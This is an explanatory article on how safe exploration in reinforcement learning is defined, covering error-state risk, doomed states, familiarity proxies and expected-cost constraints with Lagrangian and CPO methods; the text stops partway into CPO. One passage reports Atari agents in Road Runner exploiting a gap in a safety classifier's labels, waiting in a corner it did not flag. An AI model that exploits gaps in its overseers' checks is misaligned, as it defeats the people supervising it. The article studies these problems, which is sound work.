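# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: definitions of safety by error states, recoverability, reachability and invariant sets

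## Trial-and-error learning and what a definition of safety must settle

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many rounds, it shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train agents to play video and board games, to control robots and to fine-tune language models.

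Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and some actions an agent might try do damage that no later learning can repair. Safe exploration is learning by interaction in which the agent's behaviour must be safe during training as well as under the final policy. Researchers in machine learning and control theory mostly agree on this definition, but they disagree about what "safe" means.

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on the path that led there. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state, or assigns a probability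 to each action. Running a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, write the return of a trajectory in the standard way:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The usual aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. Expected return is an average, so a policy can score very well and still occasionally end in disaster.

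Control engineers describe the same situation as $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ the action and $w$ a disturbance, which is anything that acts on the system but isn't chosen by the controller, such as a gust of wind. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, point out that the two notations are equivalent, because a random $w$ produces transition probabilities. But the two notations usually come with different assumptions and aims. In robust control, a classical branch of the subject, engineers assume only that the disturbance stays within known bounds, and look for a controller that can handle every value within them.

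### A car and a wall

A toy problem is enough to tell the definitions apart. A car is $d$ whole metres from a wall and has speed $v$, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step the driver changes the speed by $a = -1$, $0$ or $+1$, staying within that range, and the car then advances by the new speed:

$$v' = v + a, \qquad d' = d - v'$$

The car crashes when $d$ is 0 or less, and it has no reverse gear. It starts at $d = 10$, $v = 0$. In each step, the speed changes before the car moves, so accelerating twice takes it to $d = 9$, $v = 1$ and then to $d = 7$, $v = 2$. If the driver then brakes to $v = 1$, the car still moves one more metre in that step.

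In the MDP for this problem, the state is the pair $(d, v)$ and every transition has probability 1. The error states are those with $d \le 0$, which the designer labels in advance as unacceptable to enter. All other states form the allowed set. The rules do not specify a reward, but there must be some reward for driving towards the wall, since the car can avoid crashing by never moving.

In a variant with slippery brakes, braking has no effect with probability 0.1. Braking from $(7, 2)$ then leads to $(6, 1)$ with probability 0.9 and to $(5, 2)$ with probability 0.1. The slip is the disturbance. In a probabilistic analysis, two slips in a row have probability 0.01, while a worst-case analysis assumes that the brakes may slip every time.

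### Why a learner makes mistakes

A driver who knows these rules can work out a good policy without driving. A reinforcement-learning agent typically starts without the transition probabilities and has to learn from experience what its actions do. It can't just keep taking the action that has looked best so far. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* explains that an unlucky early sample can make the best action look worse than a mediocre one, so that the agent never picks it again and never discovers the mistake.

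So the agent has to explore, taking actions that do not currently look best in order to learn from them. The simplest method is ε-greedy, in which the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Another is optimism, in which the agent treats any action it has barely tried as if it gave a very high reward, until it has evidence to the contrary. The R-max algorithm does this by adding a bonus, equal to the largest reward in the MDP, to every transition the agent does not yet know well. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a good theoretical reason to favor optimism. It proves that under uniformly random exploration the regret, the shortfall against the best policy, can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

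Neither ε-greedy nor R-max exploration takes account of danger, as Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. An ε-greedy driver close to the wall will sometimes accelerate at random. An R-max driver is arguably worse because it assigns the highest possible reward to unfamiliar transitions, so until it has hit the wall, it may well do so on purpose. Amodei and colleagues suspected that exploration strategies that follow one coherent plan over many steps could do more harm than random actions.

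If an agent can learn about actions only by trying them, a better rule for choosing actions does not help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) call this problem hopeless because "any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster" and the agent cannot tell which.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) also argued, in *Trial without Error*, that a model-free agent avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. Such an agent learns which actions lead to high reward without building a model of the dynamics. The researchers defined certain events in three Atari games as catastrophes (in Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen) and counted them. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game.

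In two of the games, Saunders and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, a penalty larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode. Catastrophes became much rarer, but their rate did not appear to be falling towards zero. In Pong, this was because a network that had avoided catastrophes for long enough forgot what it had learned about the penalty, and had to cause more of them to learn it again. An estimate of one mistake per hazard is therefore too low for agents of this kind.

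A person watched for four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic action, and then a classifier trained to imitate that person took over. This worked in two games out of three. The agents in Pong and Space Invaders had no catastrophes, but in Road Runner the death rate only fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The knowledge of what was dangerous came from outside the agents' own trials. How much outside knowledge an agent needs when the dynamics are unknown is a separate and hard question.

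Errors during exploration matter little in a simulator, where an Atari agent can die a million times while learning a game without doing any harm. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, distinguish training in a virtual environment and then deploying the finished policy from learning on the real system while it operates. Training in a virtual environment needs no safe exploration if the simulator is accurate enough. But robotics and driving rarely have such a simulator, and a policy trained in simulation explores again when engineers fine-tune it on the real machine. Saunders and colleagues add that for many tasks nobody can simulate people accurately, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

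Plaut and colleagues note that theoretical guarantees for online reinforcement learning also typically assume either that no action has irreversible effects or that someone resets the agent at the start of every episode. The reset assumption holds for a simulated car that returns to $d = 10$ after a crash, but not for a real car, which stays where it crashed.

### Choices behind any definition

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) lists four meanings of "safe reinforcement learning" in the literature: consistent performance, respect for safety constraints, an objective that matches what people really want, and a way for people to intervene. Safe exploration mostly concerns constraints. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to formulate them. Defining safety requires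 at least five choices, and papers often leave one or two of them implicit.

A definition of safety must settle what kind of thing to call safe. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) applies the word to actions, states and policies, and defines all three in terms of which transitions do damage. Yang and colleagues apply it to state-action pairs. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, hold that only policies can properly be called safe. In their small example MDP, a safe policy and an unsafe one use the same action in the same state, and safety depends on how many times the agent passes through that state. One can also judge a whole trajectory by adding up the harm along it. An older line of work calls a policy risky if its return varies a lot. Geibel and Wysotzki objected to this with the example of a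 chemical plant, where the return is the plant's yield. They thought it wrong to measure an explosion that kills people on the same scale as yield.

A definition of safety must also specify the time span it covers. Some constraints apply at every step, and others apply to the total over an episode. Yang and colleagues require safety over an infinite future, because in their setting nobody can halt the system just before it enters a bad state. A check that looks only one step ahead would classify a car as safe even if it was going to crash on the step after.

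A definition of safety must settle how certain it is that the constraints will hold. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels: a constraint that always holds, one that holds with some stated probability, and one that the method only encourages. They place limits on average cost in the weakest group. The strength of a probabilistic guarantee also depends on the time span it covers. If a car is 99% safe at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting through a hundred steps safely is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A 99% guarantee for the whole run is therefore much stronger. A limit on average violations leaves open how they are spread across runs, since an average of 0.1 per run could mean one violation in every tenth run or ten violations in every hundredth.

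A definition of safety must settle whether constraints apply during training, during deployment (the period when the finished policy is in use), or both. The standard definition of the field, from García and Fernández's *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), leaves this open because the agent respects constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". For Yang and colleagues, safe exploration requires every intermediate policy to be safe, as well as the last one. Wachi and colleagues constrain the optimal policy throughout their work, which does not by itself limit what the agent tries while learning. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists few violations in training and a safe final policy as separate goals that can conflict, because a cautious learner may never test a route that would have turned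 out faster or even safer.

The remaining choice is whose knowledge of the dynamics counts. People ultimately want safety under the true dynamics, but a learning agent does not have access to them. It could use its best estimate, as Hans and colleagues did, but Moldovan and Abbeel criticised this because a best estimate carries no information about its uncertainty. Suppose a driver thinks it equally likely that a car's brakes always work and that they never do. Averaging the two possibilities gives a car whose brakes work half the time, which will almost always stop if it has enough room. By the driver's own belief, however, the real car has an even chance of having no brakes at all. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore define safety relative to a belief, a probability distribution over possible dynamics. Yang and colleagues instead use a set of possible next states for each action, without probabilities,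 and require every state in the set to be acceptable. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly requires a policy to meet its constraints under the worst of several plausible models.

### Where the question came from

The early cases came from industrial control. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) studied a tank that feeds a distillation column and must keep its level and concentrations within set ranges despite random inflow. Hans and colleagues simulated a gas turbine that can "hum" badly enough at high power to damage itself, and wanted an agent to gather data without ever causing that damage.

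In robotics, Moldovan and Abbeel started from two examples. People learning to fly a model helicopter lift it barely off the ground and put it straight back down, and skiers avoid a valley with no lift out of it. They tested their method on Martian terrain. Brunke and colleagues estimated that by 2021 the literature on safe reinforcement learning had grown within a few years from tens of publications to more than a thousand.

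In 2016, Amodei and colleagues included safe exploration in their AI safety agenda as one of five research problems about accidents. Their example was an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop into an electrical socket. They granted that engineers can often hard-code ways to avoid the dangers, for instance with an override that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too low. That works when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every danger for an agent that runs a power grid.

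*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) is a useful corrective to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It examines accidents with self-driving vehicles and blames them less on the technology than on the people and companies around it. In one case, US investigators named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause, a problem that no definition of safe exploration would have fixed.

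Five definitions have come out of this work:

- A policy is safe if it never enters an error state, or does so with a small enough probability.
- A policy is safe if the average total cost of its violations stays below a limit.
- Exploration is safe if the agent can, with high enough probability, still get back to a home state whenever someone calls it back.
- A state is safe if the agent can keep out of the error states from there even against the worst disturbance considered.
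- An agent is safe while it stays inside a set of states where, from every member, some action is certain to keep it in the set.

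## Safety as avoiding error states

The simplest way to define safety is to list the states an agent must not enter, and to call a policy safe if it is unlikely enough ever to enter one. Geibel and Wysotzki made this precise. Their error states are terminal, which means that the agent's control ends as soon as it enters one. There may be other terminal states, such as a goal, that do no harm. The risk of a state $x$ under a policy $\pi$ is the probability that a run starting in $x$ ever reaches the set of error states $\Phi$:

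$$\rho^{\pi}(x) = P(\exists i:\ x_i \in \Phi \mid x_0 = x)$$

An error state has risk 1 and a harmless terminal state has risk 0. The risk of any other state depends on the policy. The user picks a limit $\omega$, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose risk is at most $\omega$.

A driver who brakes at every step in the car with slippery brakes has a crash risk of 0.1 at $(d=1, v=1)$. The brakes work with probability 0.9 and stop the car where it is; otherwise it hits the wall. At $(2,2)$, a slip causes a crash and successful braking leads to $(1,1)$, so the risk is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. At $(4,3)$, a slip leads to $(1,3)$, where a crash is unavoidable, and successful braking leads to $(2,2)$, so the risk is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.19 = 0.271$. With a risk limit of 0.2, constant braking is therefore acceptable from $(2,2)$ but not from $(4,3)$.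 At $(2,1)$, one unit farther from the wall than $(1,1)$, the risk is only 0.01 because the brakes must slip twice in a row to cause a crash.

### Risk as a sum of costs

Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate expected sums of rewards, and the probability of ever reaching something does not look like a sum. Geibel and Wysotzki turn it into one by adding an absorbing state $\eta$, which the agent never leaves. From any terminal state, harmless or not, the agent moves on to $\eta$. The move from an error state to $\eta$ costs 1, and every other move costs 0. A run therefore costs either 1 in total or nothing, and the average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1:

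$$\rho^{\pi}(x) = E\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \bar r_i \,\middle|\, x_0 = x\right]$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the cost at step $i$. Because the cost is incurred on leaving an error state, the error states themselves have the correct risk of 1. In this form, a limit on risk is a special case of an expected-cost constraint.

The sum has no discount factor. A discount factor of 0.9 would lower the computed risk of $(4,3)$ from 0.271 to 0.213, because a crash two or three steps away would count for less. The policy would then appear to meet a limit of 0.25 that it actually exceeds. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that discounting underestimates the risk. They still allow it because it guarantees that their learning algorithm converges, but they suggest checking the limit against the undiscounted risk.

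### Why a large penalty is not enough

Many designers take a simpler approach, keeping a single reward and subtracting a large amount whenever the agent enters an error state. Geibel and Wysotzki reject this because the designer then doesn't know how large the risk is. With a penalty of 1,000, for example, the chance of an accident is unknown until someone works out the best policy under that penalty.

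In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) later worked out when penalising failure is enough to make optimal policies avoid it. If the dynamics are deterministic and failure follows within some bounded time once it has become unavoidable, there is always a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure wherever it can. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory. The penalty may have to be enormous, though, to offset discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, a crash fifty steps away counts for about one two-hundredth as much as a crash now.

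The result no longer holds if the designer tolerates some risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.1. One action is harmless and earns nothing, while the other earns 1 and leads to failure. The best policy always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10, and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, the two actions are worth the same, so every mixture of them is optimal, including the policy that always fails. No penalty therefore reliably produces a policy that takes the risky action exactly one time in ten, even if that is what the designer wants.

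In practice, people set penalties without working out the risk at all. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. Nine of them gave enough detail for a simple check: does the function prefer a trip that ends in a crash halfway, or a car that stays parked? Seven of the nine preferred the crash. For all nine, Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. None of the functions required a car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where this is fair enough.)

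The algorithm that Geibel and Wysotzki propose is close to a penalty method. It maximises $\xi V^{\pi} - \rho^{\pi}$, where $V^{\pi}$ is the expected return, $\rho^{\pi}$ is the risk and $\xi$ is a weight. The agent first learns a policy with $\xi = 0$, which minimises only risk. It then raises $\xi$ step by step, relearning each time, until the risk exceeds the limit $\omega$. If return and risk have the same discount factor, maximising this objective is equivalent to subtracting $1/\xi$ from the reward for entering an error state. The agent still keeps a separate estimate of the risk throughout, so the user can see how risky the policy is under each penalty. The method is a heuristic. It considers only deterministic policies, but the best policy under a risk limit is sometimes stochastic.

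### The feed tank

Geibel and Wysotzki tested the algorithm on their simulated feed tank. At each of 16 steps, the controller chooses how much liquid to let out. The reward is minus the squared deviation of the outflow from its target of 0.8. The tank level starts at 0.4, and any level below 0.25 or above 0.75 is an error state. With average inflows and a constant outflow of 0.8, the level peaks at 0.74, so very little extra inflow would push it above 0.75.

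The tank example shows that low variance does not always mean low risk. A controller that always lets out 0.8 earns a return of exactly 0 in every run. This is the best possible return, and it never varies, even if the level keeps leaving its range. Geibel and Wysotzki tried an existing algorithm, by Neuneier and Mihatsch, that has a setting for how averse the agent is to bad returns. It found the constant controller, and changing the setting made no difference, because the return does not depend on the tank's level.

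When Geibel and Wysotzki allowed a 10% chance of violation, their learned controller had a squared deviation of 0.02, against 0.0484 for an earlier analytical method. With a 20% allowance, the figures were 0.0076 and 0.0123. Some of this advantage came from the learned controller's ability to react to the current level, whereas the analytical method fixed the whole schedule in advance. When their algorithm also had to produce a fixed schedule, it did better than the analytical method at 20% (0.0104) but worse at 10% (0.0622). In a harder version with limits on the concentrations of two substances, the lowest risk they reached was 6.2%, so the algorithm would not have found a controller that met a 5% limit.

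These are the risks of the finished controllers. During training, the agent learned what a violation was by causing violations in the simulator, so the limit on risk did not make its exploration safe.

### Doomed states

Hans and colleagues aim to prevent damage during exploration. They call a transition fatal if its reward is below a threshold $\tau$, and they base their other definitions on this one. The table applies these definitions to the toy car with brakes that always work, treating a crash as fatal.

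| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supercritical (doomed) state | No policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never follows | $(3,3)$ |
| Critical state | Not doomed, but at least one action may be fatal or lead to a doomed state | $(4,3)$ |
| Safe state | Neither doomed nor critical | $(10,0)$ |

At $(3,3)$ the car is three metres from the wall and has not hit it yet. Braking once takes the car to $(1,2)$, and braking again takes it into the wall. At $(4,3)$, one metre further back, the driver can still stop, but only by braking at every step. A rule that only forbids entering an error state at the next step would let the car reach $(1,2)$, where every action breaks the rule.

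Hans and colleagues define a safe policy by two requirements. In safe states, it takes only actions that cannot lead to a critical or doomed state or cause a fatal transition. From every critical state, it returns to a safe state in a finite number of steps without a fatal transition. Because of the second requirement, a policy can avoid all damage and still not count as safe. For example, once the toy car has stopped at $(1,0)$, it can stay there forever without harm. But the state is critical, because accelerating would cause a crash, and with no reverse gear the car can never get back to a safe state. The toy car therefore has no safe policy, even though it can easily avoid the wall.

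If the brakes can slip, every moving state is doomed under Hans and colleagues' definition. The definition counts any positive probability of a fatal transition, and there is always some chance that the brakes slip every time until the car hits the wall. Constant braking has a risk of one in ten billion from $(10,1)$ and one in ten from $(1,1)$, but both states get the same classification. For random dynamics, the probability in Geibel and Wysotzki's definition is much more useful.

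### The gas turbine

The simulation that Hans and colleagues built to test their scheme has two state variables, fuel $f$ and humming $h$. At each step the agent raises fuel by 0.05, lowers it by 0.05 or keeps it the same. The new humming and the reward are

$$h_{t+1} = \max\left(2 f_{t+1} h_t,\ \tfrac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right), \qquad r_t = 4 f_{t+1}^2 - \left(\frac{h_{t+1} - f_{t+1}/5}{5}\right)^2$$

and a transition is fatal if its reward is below $-1$. More fuel means more reward, but above $f = 0.5$ the humming grows at every step.

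A turbine at $f = 0.95$ with a humming of 1 cannot avoid a fatal transition, even though the step that led to this state earned a reward of about 3.6, roughly three times the optimal policy's average. If the agent cuts fuel at every step from then on, the humming rises to 1.8, 3.1, 4.9, 7.3 and 10.3, and the fifth step earns about $-2.2$. Cutting fuel more slowly makes the humming grow more. Hans and colleagues say the particular difficulty of their benchmark is that many states that look fine by their current reward lead inevitably to a fatal transition.

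An agent that maximises the expected sum of rewards might not notice, since a few very good steps can pay for a fatal one. Hans and colleagues therefore change the Bellman equation, the recursive formula from which many reinforcement-learning algorithms calculate the value of an action. The ordinary version adds the next reward to the discounted value of what follows. Theirs keeps only the lowest reward to come:

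$$Q^*_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\left[ R^a_{s,s'},\ \max_{a'} Q^*_{\min}(s',a') \right]$$

For each possible next state $s'$, one compares the immediate reward $R^a_{s,s'}$ with the best minimum the agent can secure from $s'$ onwards, and takes the smaller. The value of the action is the worst of these results over all possible next states. If a crash earns $-1$ and every other step earns 0, then braking at $(3,3)$ has an immediate reward of 0 and a $Q^*_{\min}$ of $-1$, as it should. (The equation also has useless solutions. Any constant no higher than the lowest reward satisfies it, so one has to look for a non-trivial solution.)

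The equation gives a backup policy, which takes over when the agent reaches an unknown state and returns it to known, safe states. An existing plant may already have a controller that can be used as the backup policy instead. Hans and colleagues combine the backup policy with a safety function, which estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took a given action once and then switched to the backup policy. The agent learns this function from the data it has collected and tries only actions that the function rates as safe.

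The agent also explores in levels. The starting state has level 0, and a state that the agent discovers by exploring an action is one level above the state where it took that action. States that it discovers while the backup policy is in control keep the current level. The agent tries all the apparently safe actions at one level before moving to the next, so the explored area grows gradually and the safety function never has to extrapolate very far.

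Hans and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, a hand-written backup policy raised fuel if it was at 0.4 or below and otherwise lowered it. In the other, the agent learned a backup policy from 324 transitions that a teacher had recorded. Both explorations were safe and covered large parts of the state space. The learned backup policy was worse than the hand-written one, so the safety function ruled out actions unnecessarily early and the agent explored less. This had very little effect on the final policies. Dynamic programming on the two data sets produced policies with average rewards of 1.164 and 1.132, and a neural-network method reached the optimum of 1.166 from either.

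Hans and colleagues say that safe exploration is "essentially solved" given a safety function and a backup policy. That is fair for the turbine, but the difficult part is getting the backup policy. In both experiments, it came from someone who already knew how to run the turbine safely. The simulated dynamics were also deterministic and had only two variables.

Defining fatal transitions by their reward, which includes power output, also lets extra power offset extra damage. The humming at which a transition becomes fatal therefore rises with fuel, from about 7.2 at $f = 0.5$ to about 10.9 at $f = 0.95$. Geibel and Wysotzki kept risk separate from reward to avoid this problem.

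### Known and unknown states

García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, assess risk by whether the agent has been near a state before, which is easier to determine during exploration. Their agent stores cases, each consisting of a state, an action and an estimated value. A state is known if it lies within a distance $\theta$ of a stored state and unknown otherwise. Their risk function uses unfamiliarity as a proxy for danger, assigning 0 to known states and 1 to unknown ones.

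The PI-SRL algorithm needs a baseline controller that is safe but mediocre. In the first stage, the agent learns to imitate this controller. Whenever the agent reaches an unknown state, the controller acts and the agent stores the new case. When the agent simply recorded everything the controller did, a simulated helicopter still kept crashing, even with 600,000 stored cases. In the second stage, the agent adds random noise to its stored actions, which takes it slightly beyond the states it knows, and the controller again takes over in unknown states. The agent updates its cases only after episodes that score close to the best one so far. The amount of noise, $\sigma$, is the risk parameter.

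In a simulated parking task, a $\sigma$ of 0.0009 caused no collisions but improved only slightly on the baseline. A $\sigma$ of 0.09 produced the highest total reward, with an average of 78.8 collisions in 500 trials. Raising it to 0.9 caused more collisions and lowered the reward. The helicopter task showed the same trade-off. At moderate noise, the agent completed 5,000 episodes without a crash. Ten times as much noise caused crashes but cut the total penalty by a factor of 2.4. García and Fernández acknowledge that PI-SRL is completely safe only if the user stops after the first stage, when the agent is no better than the controller it copied.

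Familiarity is a reasonable proxy for safety when nearby states are about equally dangerous, but sometimes they are not. In the toy car, $(4,3)$ and $(3,3)$ are only a metre apart, yet only one of them is doomed. García and Fernández acknowledge that if the known region borders directly on error states, the agent will often explore into them. Familiar states can also become dangerous when the dynamics change. When García and Fernández tripled the steering noise in the parking task, the agent kept hitting the wall even with $\sigma$ set to 0.

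### Where the labels come from

All these schemes require someone to define what counts as an error, whether by listing states, setting a reward threshold or supplying a controller that avoids errors. The calculated risk omits any hazard the designer forgets, and if nothing is labeled an error, it is zero for every policy.

A careful expert avoids doomed states as well as error states, so a learner that infers the labels by watching the expert can't tell the two apart. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) showed that inferring constraints from demonstrations recovers the states where failure is inevitable, rather than those where it has already happened. This set depends on the dynamics of the system that produced the demonstrations. A learner that watched the toy car would mark $(3,3)$ as forbidden. If the car then got brakes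 twice as strong, it could easily stop from there, but the state would still be labelled forbidden. With worse brakes, the learned labels would permit states from which the car can no longer stop.

The experiments by Saunders and colleagues in 2017 show that an agent tends to find errors in a safety classifier's training labels when it can gain from them. In Road Runner, an Atari game in which a coyote chases a bird, the agents tended to die at a particular moment on the first level because this let them replay part of it for more points. An early version of the classifier meant to block deaths worked well for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote, and the classifier did not recognise the danger. The researchers looked through the 20,000 frames they had trained it on and spent 20 minutes correcting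 labels. After retraining, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

### Learning what an error is

The most serious objection to basing safe exploration on error states is that a learner may have to enter an error state to identify it. García and Fernández found this problem when they tested Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm, which learns its risk estimates from experience. In the helicopter task, the algorithm took about 3,000 episodes to learn the risk function and crashed often until then. In a business simulation where the error state was bankruptcy, it went bankrupt too rarely to learn the risk.

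The human blocking that Saunders and colleagues used avoids the problem because the agent can attempt catastrophes but never cause them. But the agent kept forgetting what it had learned, and it still attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode after mastering Pong. With further learning switched off, the rate was 0.003, and it fell to zero when the agent also always chose its top-rated action. The classifier that had replaced the human therefore had to stay on permanently.

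Human labelling was also slow, especially with careful agents. The time it takes is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples. In Pong, where the classifier had to learn that the paddle should keep away from the bottom of the screen, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, or about four and a half hours in total. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted only about one catastrophe in every 100,000 observations. Starting with an agent like that would have taken 110 days of human work. The researchers had also chosen only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. This would not work for the gas turbine, where the correction has to come five steps earlier.

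Without a human, the learner has to rely on assumptions. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 and can lose any amount, but similar situations have similar outcomes, and the policy is known to do well in the most familiar one. They prove that an agent that always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, can have infinite expected regret. Even a cautious algorithm cannot guarantee that its average regret shrinks to zero if there are $T$ rounds and every situation is at a distance $T$ from familiar ones, because a single trial may lose an amount proportional to $T$, and never trying may give up a reward of $T$. If situations come from a fixed distribution, an algorithm can give this guarantee by acting only in a region around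 the familiar ones, and only while the evidence does not show harm.

Recent algorithms make the same compromise. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) aims to learn a near-optimal policy without visiting unsafe states. It collects data with a policy meant to stay inside a safe set, which somebody has to design by hand or derive from existing data, but in practice it still allows a small probability of leaving the set. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* starts without knowledge of the dynamics and allows for violations that may be unavoidable.

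## Safety as a limit on expected cost

Geibel and Wysotzki's risk counts at most one failure per run, which suits crashes and explosions. Many other harms can happen repeatedly in a run, and a robot that bumps into the furniture twenty times does worse than one that bumps into it once. In deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network, the usual approach is to assign a cost to every step and limit the average total cost of a run. Risk is the special case in which a run's total cost is either 0 or 1.

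The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which is an MDP with one or more cost functions and a limit on each. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the expected cost of a policy in the same way as its expected return:

$$J_C(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

With a single cost function, the agent's problem is

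$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return, $C$ is the cost of a transition and $d$ is the limit, or budget. A policy is safe if its expected cost is within the budget.

In the example of the car with slippery brakes, the car is at $(2,1)$ and the trip ends when it stops or crashes. Stopping one metre from the wall earns 1 and every other outcome earns nothing. A crash costs 1, the budget is 0.05, and there is no discounting. The driver has two sensible options. Braking at once has a crash risk of 0.01, but it usually stops the car two metres from the wall, so it earns only 0.09 on average. Coasting for one step and then braking earns 0.9 on average, but its crash risk of 0.1 is over the budget. The best policy is to coast with probability 4/9 and otherwise brake at once, because this brings the expected cost to exactly 0.05.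 This policy counts as safe even though it takes a 10% risk of crashing whenever it coasts.

For a small problem with known dynamics, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. A learning agent with a neural network needs another method.

### Putting a price on violations

The most common method turns the limit into a price. It combines return and cost in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

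The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is never negative and acts as the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between two updates. The agent first improves its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with $\lambda$ times the cost subtracted from the reward. The algorithm then compares the policy's average cost with the budget and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\right)$$

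where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The price rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing a benchmark of that name, compares this to a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine in advance. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

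In the example at $(2,1)$, coasting is better than braking when $0.9 - 0.1\lambda$ is greater than $0.09 - 0.01\lambda$, that is, when $\lambda$ is below 9. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\alpha$ is 10. The driver coasts, the cost is 0.05 over budget, and each update raises $\lambda$ by 0.5. It takes 18 updates to reach 9, and until then every policy crashes twice as often as the budget allows. Once $\lambda$ is above 9, the driver always brakes at once, and each update lowers $\lambda$ by 0.4 until coasting is better again. The driver then keeps switching between the two. The average cost over all these policies approaches 0.05, but each policy is either well over the budget or well under it.

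Neural-network policies change more gradually, but they also oscillate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, explain this with control theory. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which makes it an integral controller, and such controllers react late. It keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit, so it is highest just when the agent no longer needs a higher multiplier, and the agent becomes too cautious. A common remedy, the PID Lagrangian method, also uses the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. This method oscillates less, but Zhang and colleagues say its settings rarely carry over from one task to another.

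Starting with a high multiplier doesn't solve the problem either. When Achiam and colleagues tried an initial multiplier of 1,000 on simple tasks, the agent respected the limit, but its return was sometimes much lower. They add that the multiplier may have fallen by the time the agent discovers a dangerous new skill. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the cost stayed roughly within the limit until around the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could.

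### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to meet the limit, and designed Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, for this purpose. It changes the policy only slightly at each update, so that data from the current policy can predict the cost of the next one. Each update has four steps:

1. The agent runs the current policy and records its rewards and costs.
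2. From this data, it estimates $g$ and $b$, the rates at which the return and the cost change as the network's parameters change.
3. It solves a simplified problem for the parameter change $\Delta$:

$$\max_{\Delta}\ g^T \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) - d + b^T \Delta \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^T H \Delta \le \delta$$

4. It checks the result against the recorded data and shortens the step if the estimated cost is over the limit.

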